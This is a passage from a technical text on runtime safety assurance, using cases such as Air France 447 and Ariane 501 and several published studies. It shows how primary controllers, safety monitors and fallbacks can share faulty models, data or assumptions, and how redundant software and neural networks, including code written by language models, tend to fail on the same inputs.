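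Most of what alternate law depends on still worked, including the control surfaces, the engines and the inertial units that measured the aircraft's attitude and acceleration. The computers still turned the pilot's forward and backward stick movements into a smooth response and adjusted the stabiliser automatically. In roll, the stick now moved the control surfaces directly, which made the aircraft more sensitive. The computers no longer protected the aircraft against stalling, because they could not rely on the airspeed.

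The crew had lost reliable airspeed readings for less than a minute. They could still see the aircraft's pitch, bank and engine power, and its altitude to within a few hundred feet. The procedure for unreliable airspeed told pilots to set a known pitch and thrust, which keep an aircraft at a safe speed without any speed measurement. The crew did not apply it. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet and stalled. As he continued to pull, the stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute.

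The angle-of-attack sensors still worked, but the cockpit did not display the angle. The stall warning used it and sounded continuously for almost a minute. Although the angle-of-attack and airspeed sensors were physically separate, the computers treated the angle as invalid when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. In the stall, the air met the aircraft at such a steep angle that the measured airspeed fell below that limit, and the warning stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured airspeed rose and the warning came back, which may have suggested to the crew that lowering the nose was wrong.

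The aircraft hit the ocean a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The ice had invalidated the assumptions behind the autopilot and normal law, but alternate law could still control the aircraft. The assumption that a surprised crew would recognise the loss of airspeed data and hold pitch and thrust proved false. The ice made this harder for the crew because it made the autopilot disconnect and the speed displays confusing at the same moment.

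### A taxiing aircraft with two possible fallbacks

Engineers can give the fallback a measurement that the primary does not use, or a task that needs less information. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, tried both in a flight simulator. Their primary controller steers a small Cessna along a runway at 5 metres per second. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error from images taken by a camera on the right wing. A simple formula turns these estimates into a steering command.

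Chakraborty and colleagues first calculated the starting positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds under this controller, at different times of day and under clear and overcast skies. This showed them why the controller failed. In the morning, for example, the network sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline. At night that marking was not visible to the network, and the aircraft stayed on the runway from the same starting point.

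They then trained a second network to predict, from the same camera image, whether the aircraft is in one of the unsafe states. They trained it on 240,000 images from three runways in the morning and at night, and tested it in the evening on those runways and two new ones. The size of the first network's error would have been a poor guide for the detector, because some large errors were harmless and some small ones led the aircraft off the runway. Disagreement between five versions of the first network also worked poorly as a warning, because in some states all five agreed on a wrong answer, as the two frozen sensors had on the A320.

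Chakraborty and colleagues set the detector's threshold to catch 99.5% of dangerous images similar to those in its training data. In the test it caught 99.2% on average and classified 89.8% of all images correctly. It gave many more false alarms at San Francisco, one of the new airports, where it classified only 72% of images correctly under a clear sky. The 99.5% guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the threshold, and images of a new runway do not.

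When the detector flags an image, one version of the fallback replaces the camera's estimate with one from another sensor, such as GPS, and steers with the same formula. Chakraborty and colleagues report far fewer unsafe states but give no figure. They simulated GPS by adding random errors of about 1 metre and 1 degree to the aircraft's true position and heading. Such errors largely cancel over time, as in the distance estimator, but a real receiver can be wrong in the same direction for many seconds, for example when buildings reflect the signal. The formula would then hold the aircraft to one side of the centreline by the size of the error. On a runway where the limit is 10 metres, an error of more than 10 metres would steer it off.

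The other version does not need the aircraft's position. It reduces the aircraft's speed by 0.01 metres per second for every flagged image, and the primary controller resumes normal control when an image looks safe again. This reduced the share of unsafe states from 25.75% to 14.83%. Some of the remaining unsafe states are so close to the edge that steering cannot save the aircraft.

Slowing down relies on working speed control, a runway that is safe to stop on, and enough room to stop. The system processes 25 images per second, and even if it flagged every one, the aircraft would need 20 seconds and 50 metres to stop. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a change only in speed, which suggests that the network keeps steering while the aircraft slows. If they again looked only ten seconds ahead, some of the improvement may be delay, since a slower aircraft takes longer to reach the edge.

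Both versions also need the detector to recognise the danger using the same image that misled the primary controller. Yellow lines on one test runway confused the steering network. The detector missed many of these failures because none of its training runways had yellow lines. When it misses a failure, the aircraft does not switch to the GPS receiver, even if the receiver is accurate.

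## Shared dynamics models and physical parameters

Even with perfect measurements, a controller needs a model of the plant to predict what a command will do. In a car, the primary's plan, the recovery region that the monitor checks, and the fallback's control law can all depend on the same model. A single wrong number in that model can make the primary unsafe, the switch to the fallback late, and the fallback too weak.

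### One friction value in three places

The braking example has so far used a deceleration of about 8 metres per second squared. That figure depends on the grip between tyres and road, which engineers express as a friction coefficient, μ. Full braking slows a car by at most μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the stopping distance is

v² / (2μg)

From 20 metres per second, a vehicle's braking distance is about 25 metres on a dry road with a friction coefficient μ of 0.8, 41 metres on a wet road with μ = 0.5, and 102 metres on ice with μ = 0.2.

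Suppose the network follows 33 metres behind a truck. The designers chose this gap because the truck might hit something and stop almost at once, and the fallback "can stop in 25 metres". The other 8 metres cover a 0.3-second delay before the brakes act and leave 2 metres to spare. The design works on a dry road. On ice, the car begins to brake 27 metres from the truck and hits it at about 17 metres per second (62 km/h). Even on the wet road, it hits the truck at about 12 metres per second (42 km/h).

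The gap was already unsafe while the network was driving normally. When the truck stops, the monitor calculates that the car is inside the recovery region, although on ice the true boundary is 102 metres from the truck. The fallback then brakes as hard as the tyres allow, which is a quarter of what the designers expected. All three errors come from assuming a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8. A neural network trained to drive in a simulator with μ = 0.8 also depends on this value, even if the number appears nowhere in its code.

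A fallback that always brakes fully does not need μ to choose its command. A gentler fallback may use the model to calculate how hard to brake. To slow a 1,500-kilogram car at 4 metres per second squared, it commands a force of 6,000 newtons. If the car carries an extra 500 kilograms, the same force slows it at only 3 metres per second squared, and the stopping distance grows from 50 metres to 67. The fallback can correct this error by measuring the deceleration and braking harder, but on ice a stronger command cannot produce more grip.

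### The cost of planning for less grip

Designers can compute the recovery region for the worst road they expect. The table shows how this affects the example car, with the same 8-metre allowance and 5-metre cars. The last two columns give the highest speed at which a 33-metre gap is enough, and how many cars one lane could carry at 20 metres per second.

| Lowest μ allowed for | Stopping distance | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Speed allowed with a 33 m gap | Cars per lane per hour |
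|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 m | 33 m | 72 km/h | 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 41 m | 49 m | 58 km/h | 1,330 |
| 0.2 | 102 m | 110 m | 38 km/h | 630 |

A recovery region computed for μ of at least 0.5 covers rain but not ice. One computed for 0.2 covers ice too, but requires a 110-metre gap even on a dry summer road. Whenever another driver moves into that gap, the car will leave its recovery region and brake hard unnecessarily. The primary also has to plan with the lower value, because if the network keeps its 33-metre gap while the monitor requires 49, the fallback will interrupt it constantly. Designers therefore have a practical reason to give both controllers the same friction value, even though a wrong value then affects both.

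The car could instead adjust the region to the road it is on, but it would need an estimate of μ. At a steady speed a car uses little of the available grip, so it moves in much the same way on ice as on asphalt until it brakes or turns hard. Designers can estimate μ from temperature readings, road reports or brief test braking, but if both controllers rely on that estimate, they also share the assumption that it is accurate.

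### Recovery regions computed before deployment

In standard Simplex, one calculation can produce both the fallback and its recovery region. Mehmood and colleagues note that designers can do this by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard type of optimisation problem, if the plant's equations and limits are linear. The model then has the form

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu

where x is the state and u the command. The matrix A describes how the plant moves by itself, and B how strongly it responds to commands. With a fallback of the form u = Kx, the state changes at the rate (A + BK)x. The designers look for a matrix P such that the quantity xᵀPx, which works like a measure of energy, always falls under this equation. The region where xᵀPx ≤ 1 is then a recovery region, as long as it lies within the safety limits, because the state could leave it only if the quantity rose.

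A and B therefore determine both K and P. If the real plant responds to commands more weakly than B implies, the fallback's commands may be too weak and the region may be too large. According to Mehmood and colleagues, there is no direct method for creating a trusted fallback and monitor for nonlinear plants, so designers often simplify the equations, which adds another source of error.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how much such simplifications matter for a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They computed the recovery regions in advance from equations in which the robot moves exactly as commanded, with no wheel slip or delay.

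Jäger and colleagues designed a multi-candidate Simplex, which has several fallbacks to choose from. They divided the possible curvatures of the path into ranges and computed a region for each, rather than a single worst-case region. During operation, the monitor checks only the regions for curvatures that the robot could meet while recovering, and accepts a state only if it lies in all of them. The same method could be used for friction in a car. It covers only the range of values that the designers chose beforehand, and it needs a correct estimate of the current value. For instance, when Jäger and colleagues estimated curvature from a longer stretch of path, they reduced the effect of noise but could underestimate sharp bends.

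To test the design, the primary controller was made to steer the wrong way. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path, even though the monitor predicted only one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead. In a second simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, the same one-cycle prediction let the robot stray by up to 3.3 metres. On the physical robot, the largest deviations were between 5.4 and 11.4 metres, depending on the fallback and the curve.

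Jäger and colleagues then made the monitor predict further ahead, so it handed over control earlier. When it predicted half a second ahead, the simulated robot stayed within 0.9 metres of the path. The physical robot stayed within 1 metre with only one fallback, but strayed 1.04 and 1.11 metres on two of the curves when it could choose between two fallbacks. With a prediction of 0.75 seconds, it never strayed more than 0.68 metres. They chose 0.6 seconds for a final test on an urban route, with a neural network as the primary controller. The robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path in three runs, not counting the start and end of the route.

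The longer prediction provides a margin for error, but the recovery regions are still calculated from equations that ignore slip. Jäger and colleagues describe this tuning as heuristic and propose including slip, delays and acceleration limits in the calculation. In their trials, the margin was large enough for one robot on the ground where they drove it, but wet leaves might require a larger margin. The second fallback does not protect against the error from ignoring slip, because both fallbacks are versions of one path-following algorithm and both recovery regions come from the same equations.

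### Checking plans during operation

In Black-Box Simplex, the monitor uses a model during operation to predict where each of the fallback's plans will lead. Mehmood and colleagues tested it on simulated F-16s flying towards one another, with collision-avoidance neural networks as the fallback. In a test with three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the monitor's required minimum of 1,500 feet.

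With 15 aircraft, the closest approach was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot more than the monitor required. That margin is enough only if the forecast is almost perfect, and Mehmood and colleagues describe a single F-16 model for both the simulated flight and the monitor's checks. Real aircraft would deviate from the forecast by more than half a foot, but they would still have some protection because the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet.

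Mehmood and colleagues checked a plan for seven robots moving in two dimensions against bounded disturbances in about 2 milliseconds. They allowed an error of up to 0.02 in each robot's position and velocity coordinates at every step. The stored commands do not respond to these errors, so the errors accumulate. Over 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, they could shift a robot by about 0.64 units along each axis, while the required separation between robots is 1.7 units. Even a small allowance for error can therefore force the robots to keep much further apart.

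A change in the plant's behaviour is harder to handle. Suppose a car with Black-Box Simplex drives from a dry road onto ice. Even if the monitor receives the new friction value immediately, it rejects every new braking plan, because none would stop the car in time, and keeps the last plan it accepted, which it had checked for a dry road. The safety proof assumes that a stored plan stays safe until the monitor replaces it, and the ice makes this false. The monitor would have had to allow for ice before the car reached it.

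*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) presents a predictive safety filter that combines the check and the fallback in one calculation. In every cycle, the filter searches for a sequence of commands that, according to the model, is physically possible, keeps the state within its limits, and ends in a set of states already known to be safe. Like other safety filters, it picks the option closest to the primary's command. If it finds no such sequence, it follows the rest of the previous cycle's plan.

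In the simplest version, the model has to be exact wherever the plan goes. A more realistic version allows for an error,

e = actual next state − predicted next state

and designers have to state a bound that e will respect with a chosen probability. The filter then plans with tighter limits the further ahead it looks. After i steps, it has reduced each limit by the fraction

ε (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

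Here ε is the allowance for the first step, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback corrects a deviation. Wabersich and Zeilinger used ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99 for a simulated pendulum. These values give a reduction of 2% after one step and about 38% after 20. With this filter, a learning controller swung the pendulum upright after eight attempts and never exceeded the permitted angles, whereas the same learning method exceeded them without the filter.

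The allowance for model error can depend on the model. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest choosing it by simulating many plants whose parameters are drawn from the model's probability distribution. This covers the uncertainty reflected in the data. If all the data came from dry roads and the distribution gives almost no weight to μ = 0.2, hardly any of the simulations will include icy roads.

In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) acknowledge that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make the filter fail. An unexpected gust, for example, may push the plant into a state from which the filter's optimisation problem has no solution, so the filter cannot find a safe plan or supply a safe command. To address this, they let the plan exceed the limits but penalise every excess. They prove that, under certain conditions, this brings the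 state back towards the region where the ordinary filter works.

The recovery plan still comes from the same model. The proof therefore covers a temporary disturbance after which the plant behaves as predicted again, but not a lasting change such as a car's tyres losing grip for the rest of the journey. The state may also remain outside its limits for some time during the recovery. That may be acceptable if a room is briefly too warm, but not if the limit keeps a car from hitting the truck ahead.

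### Measuring the error in the model

RSimplex corrects for some model errors while the plant is running. Wang and colleagues add a term to the linear model:

rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + f

The term f stands for everything the model leaves out, such as extra friction from a damaged wheel. The monitor compares the change predicted by Ax + Bu with how the state actually changes, and smooths the difference to estimate f. In one version, the fallback subtracts this estimate from its usual command, so that u = Kx − (estimate of f). This is similar to the overloaded car measuring its weak deceleration and braking harder.

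The fallback cannot cancel f completely, because the smoothing removes fast changes. Wang and colleagues prove that the real state stays within a fixed distance of the path that the model without f would follow. They shrink the recovery region by that distance. The region becomes smaller as the designers allow for more damage, and it can disappear. A faster filter or a more forceful fallback reduces the distance, but either can make the system less robust.

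The monitor switches control to the fallback if the estimate of f exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the recovery region. Wang and colleagues first tried the design on a simulated pendulum balanced on a cart. After four seconds, they raised the friction of the cart's wheels. The estimate crossed the threshold almost immediately, even while the primary controller was issuing random commands. With the fallback switched on, the pendulum swayed briefly and then settled.

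Wang and colleagues ran 5,000 aircraft simulations in which damage tripled the size of the disturbances and added a vibration of 30 cycles per second. The monitor almost always detected the damage quickly. When they raised the vibration to 150 cycles per second, the monitor missed it. The filter in this simulation lets through only about a tenth of such a fast signal, so a vibration of size 0.6 appears as about 0.06, less than the normal disturbance of 0.2. Wang and colleagues point out that the second trigger would still act once the state reached the edge of the recovery region, but the aircraft would take much longer to settle.

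In a test of the whole design, the primary began to issue random commands after 0.25 seconds. The estimate of f did not change, because nothing was wrong with the aircraft. The handover came at 0.56 seconds, when the state reached the edge of the region. The simulated aircraft was then damaged at one second and again at two seconds, which raised the main disturbances to three and then ten times their original size. The fallback still returned it to steady flight.

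RSimplex therefore needs a less accurate model than standard Simplex, but it still assumes that A, B and an upper limit on f are known. The monitor and the fallback use the same A and B. Wang and colleagues mention that the fallback could have its own estimator, but it would have the same structure and differ only in its settings. Ice does not fit these assumptions well because it limits the effect of a braking command, which changes B rather than f. Wang and colleagues exclude actuator failures, which have a similar effect. The monitor would also detect little difference between ice and asphalt until the car braked.

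### Ariane 501 and a velocity range from another rocket

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost on 4 June 1996 because its two redundant inertial reference units, which measure orientation and motion, shared an assumption about how the rocket would move. One unit was active and the other was on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), they had identical hardware and software, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

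Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of the flight, because on earlier Ariane rockets this had allowed engineers to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. It calculated the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 had a considerably higher horizontal velocity early in its flight than Ariane 4, and the horizontal bias became too large to convert.

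The conversion failed first in the standby unit, which shut down as its specification required. The active unit shut down for the same reason in the next data cycle, 72 milliseconds later. The rocket lost guidance 30 seconds after lift-off, according to ESA's *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996). With no working unit to switch to, the main computer treated a diagnostic message from the active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of flight, began to break up and destroyed itself.

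Engineers had looked for this type of error and identified seven variables that could cause it. They protected only four to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they believed each had a physical limit or a large safety margin. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification.

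The units were designed to shut down after an error because the designers expected random hardware faults, for which an identical spare is a sensible remedy. Here the rule shut down two units with working hardware. Simplex would address part of this problem, since both units contained the same unprotected conversion. But the conversion was harmless on Ariane 4 and became dangerous only because an assumption about the rocket's motion was no longer true. A second team writing different software for the standby unit would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the new trajectory, and might have chosen the same range.

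The Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated acceleration signals and a turntable would have exposed the fault. The project simulated the complete flight many times, but with software models in place of both inertial units. The remedies in ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* include complete tests with realistic data and as much real equipment as possible, and a rule that no sensor may stop sending its best available data. The Board also wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, which engineers could have compared with Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

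## Shared training data and similar design choices

A flawed specification, like the one for Ariane 501's inertial units, can mislead every team that works from it. Software engineers once hoped that separate teams' other mistakes would be unrelated. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without contact, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Engineers who train two neural networks separately have a similar hope that the networks will make unrelated mistakes. Researchers have tested these hopes mainly on ordinary programs and image classifiers, and much less on controllers.

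### Why some inputs defeat several versions

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how programmers who work independently can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write a given program, and measured the difficulty of an input x by θ(x), the proportion whose version would fail on it.

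The model assumes that successive inputs are independent, but a car on a difficult stretch of road receives almost the same sensor reading many times a second. For a controller, x is therefore better defined as a whole mission than as one reading.

A version picked at random fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the inputs that the system meets in use. Now pick a second version, also at random. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of the first programmer has no influence on the choice of the second. Averaging over all inputs gives

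P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the value if the two versions failed independently, and the variance of θ is the excess over that value. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, meaning that the inputs are equally hard. Keeping the programmers apart makes the choice of programmers independent, but it does not make the failures independent if some inputs are harder than others.

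Suppose each version has a failure probability of θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, which is 100 times the 0.000001 expected under independence. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1%, so the second fails 1 time in 10 instead of 1 time in 1,000. The second version still works in nine out of ten cases where the first fails, which may well justify adding it.

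A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single version. If a fraction θ of programmers get an input wrong, the wrong answer wins a vote among three versions with probability 3θ² − 2θ³. When θ is 60%, that probability is about 65%, and it rises to about 68% with five versions. A fallback has an advantage over a vote here because one correct controller is enough if the monitor hands over to it in time.

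Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that come from different development methods. Method A then has its own difficulty function θ_A, and method B has θ_B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would.

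In the example above, each method has 10,000 hard inputs in every million and fails on a tenth of them. The number of joint failures depends on how many of the hard inputs are the same:

| Inputs hard for both methods, per million | Joint failures per million |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 (as under independence) |
| 0 | 0 |

Positive covariance can add up to 99 joint failures, while negative covariance can remove only the one expected under independence. Designers therefore gain much by reducing the overlap to the level expected under independence, but almost nothing by reducing it further.

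Littlewood and Miller's model suits a primary controller and its fallback better than the original model does, because designers build the two controllers by different methods and for different tasks. But a description of the methods isn't enough to calculate the covariance, which has to come from tests or from an argument about which situations are hard for both controllers.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

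Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program from one specification without discussing it. The program reads simulated radar reflections and determines whether to launch an interceptor against a missile by checking 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. It returns 241 yes-or-no results.

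A version entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random tests. Each version got a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if any of its 241 results was wrong.

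Most of the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, slightly less than 1%. Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates imply only about 126 under independence. The test statistic was

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where K is the observed number of joint failures, n the number of tests, and P the probability of a joint failure if versions fail independently. Independent versions would give a z above 2.33 only about once in 100 experiments. The result was 100.51. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed at once.

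The shared failures occurred in versions written by students who had attended different classes. A version from California failed on all 323 inputs that caused one Virginia version to fail. If the two had failed independently, they would most likely have had no failing input in common.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and checked only one of the two.

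Versions that shared a mistake did not always fail together. Each of the four versions with the cosine mistake failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but the mistake made two or more fail together on only eight inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* also reports that many joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs. Finding no common bug in the code of a primary and its fallback therefore does not show that they will fail on different occasions.

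### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually and followed no prescribed development method, and that 200 tests were far too few. They also considered the problem too small, since its specification was 6 pages long, compared with 64 for their own latest experiment. They believed a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. As evidence, they cited their latest experiment, in which they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed from six versions before acceptance.

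Knight and Leveson answered that their versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests only decided whether a program could enter the experiment, and the students had already tested their own programs. Much of the long specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers fewer chances to differ.

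Their reply to the count of identical faults matters most for redundancy in general. They pointed out that a system fails when its versions fail on the same input, whether or not their faults are identical, and that the UCLA team had not published the failure data needed to test for independence. A separate NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had tested for independence and also rejected it.

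The objection about scale has some merit, although the UCLA program was small too, at under 1,300 lines. Both groups relied on students, and Knight and Leveson agreed that professionals might produce different results, though not necessarily fewer joint failures. They had said from the start that their result applied to one program and might not extend to others. Nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods, so the critics' belief that a more rigorous process would help remained untested.

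Redundancy still reduced failures in these data. A majority vote among three versions failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single version, an improvement by a factor of about 17. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been several hundred.

### Programs written by language models

Language models have largely removed the other objection to N-version programming, its cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification, but replaced the students with coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing, running and correcting programs. They combined five agent systems with 23 models from several companies and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a version that passed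 200 random tests.

On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 versions never failed. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent (z = 29.2). Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues could compare 146 pairs of versions written in different languages where both had failed at least once, and 81 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

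Most of these failures came from calculating the wrong circle. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form a long, flat triangle. A smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles. Knight and Leveson had found no ambiguity behind the common faults in 1986, although the rounding of angles caused problems then too.

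When Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions, voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Judging from these counts, about 18 versions seem to have shared the same 419 failing inputs. Any group with two of those versions fails on these inputs, however good its third member is.

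In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had 12 language models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, with three prompt styles and five tries for each combination. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, including inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed.

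Nogueira and colleagues measured how much of the possible benefit a majority vote delivers:

effectiveness = actual gain in reliability / gain expected if failures were independent

Here reliability is the share of cases in which a program, or the majority of a group, passes every test. It rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. Effectiveness was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five, so both realised less than half of the gain that independence would have given. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, effectiveness was only 0.27 and 0.24. Changing the programming language made less difference than changing the model, and changing the prompt made hardly any.

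The choice of models mattered much more. The pair of models with the least similar failures, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached an effectiveness of 0.59 in groups of three and 0.69 in groups of five. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which had a reliability of 0.98 on its own. The best pair reached 0.97.

The baseline in this study treats every test as equally hard, so part of the measured dependence is the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, in which some tests defeat many programs. The source of the dependence makes no difference to a user, because the vote fails either way. Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it.

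The two studies reach different conclusions about voting because they make different comparisons. Ron and colleagues compare a random group with a random single version, which is the right comparison for a team that cannot tell its good versions from its bad ones. All 48 of their versions had passed the entry tests, so those tests could not have identified the one that later failed 10,469 times. Nogueira and colleagues also compare a group with the best single model, which is the comparison that matters to a team that knows which model is best.

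Neither study involved controllers, and newer models may fail less often or in less similar ways. Still, a team that uses one language model to write both a fallback and its monitor should expect some of the same misunderstandings to appear in both.

### Tests of redundant image classifiers

A neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than from a programmer, so in Eckhardt and Lee's model θ(x) becomes the share of training runs that would produce a network that fails on x. Training runs can differ in their data, architecture (the number and type of layers) and random initial weights.

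Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, varied all three in pairs of small networks. One set of networks classified handwritten letters and the other classified small photographs of animals and vehicles. They measured the correlation ρ between the two networks' errors, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if both networks always fail on the same images. If each network fails with probability p, then

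P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

In the earlier example with 1% hard inputs, the correlation is only about 0.1, yet joint failures are 100 times as frequent as they would be under independence. Gottschalk and colleagues found much higher correlations. The table shows their correlations and accuracies, along with the share of images that both networks get wrong, calculated from the formula.

| Difference between the two networks | Letters: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong | Photographs: ρ | Accuracy | Both wrong |
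|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers only | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Architecture and method of setting initial weights | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
| Training data | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
| All of these | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Only separate training data noticeably reduced the correlation, but it also made the networks less accurate. As a result, the number of images that both networks got wrong did not fall for letters and rose for photographs. A designer who measured only the correlation would have wrongly concluded that the pair had improved.

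The errors also coincided most where the networks were most confident. For the one-eighth of images with the most confident answers, the correlation was at least 0.99. Some of these images may have been mislabeled, but a monitor that relies on disagreement or a drop in confidence to detect errors would miss such cases.

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to train two networks to fail on different images. They added a training penalty that grew whenever one network gave a high probability to the other's wrong answer. With a mild penalty, the correlation fell to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the pair's combined answer rose from 93.5% by almost 1 percentage point. With the heaviest penalty, the correlation fell below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy dropped from 91% to about 72%.

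Groups of five networks showed the same limit. After ordinary training, at least one of the five was right on 96% of the letters, so all five were wrong on about 4%. If their errors were independent, networks of the same accuracy would all be wrong on only a few letters in a million. A moderate penalty raised the 96% to 97%. A heavy penalty lowered it to 93% because four of the five networks became much less accurate, with the worst recognising only 39% of letters.

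Different inputs brought the networks closer to independence than the penalty did. Gottschalk and colleagues showed five networks the same three-dimensional digits, each from a different angle, to imitate different sensors. Each network was right on only 70% to 82% of the digits, but at least one was right on 97%. The average correlation was about 0.24, which is still far from independence. Five views of one digit are also more alike than a camera image and a radar signal, so the result is little guide to how real sensors would perform.

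Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, found that a large enough difference in architecture can reduce shared errors. They compared pairs of digit classifiers on 10,000 images and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. Two variants of a simple network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, gave the same wrong answer on 112 images. When one of these was paired with a convolutional network, which detects local patterns in the image, the number fell to 19. The architectures that Gottschalk and colleagues tested differed by only one layer, which may explain why changing the architecture had no effect in their experiment.

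The convolutional network made only 42 errors, and the simple network repeated almost half of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on fewer than one image in 10,000. The two networks also disagreed on 158 images. In a car, each disagreement would require a safe response, even though at least one network was usually right.

Both experiments are several years old and used small networks on simple images, so their exact figures are weak evidence about a modern driving system. They also tested images one at a time, whereas a controller acts on a stream of images. It can sometimes correct a bad estimate using the next image, but an error that persists across images can steer a vehicle off the road. The taxiing aircraft studied by Chakraborty and colleagues is closer to this situation, and five versions of its steering network also sometimes agreed on a wrong position.

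### One dataset behind the policy, the monitor and the fallback

In reinforcement learning, the monitor and the fallback are often neural networks as well. A safety critic estimates how risky the policy's next action is. If the estimate is too high, a recovery policy takes over and tries to return the plant to a safe state. Engineers may train all three networks on the same recorded experience.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its total error on the recorded examples. If no example comes from an icy road, nothing the network does on ice affects this total. Two networks that respond to ice in opposite ways can therefore have exactly the same error. Their behaviour on ice results from weights that training fitted to other roads. When the policy, the critic and the recovery policy are trained on the same data, this gap leaves all three unconstrained in the same region.

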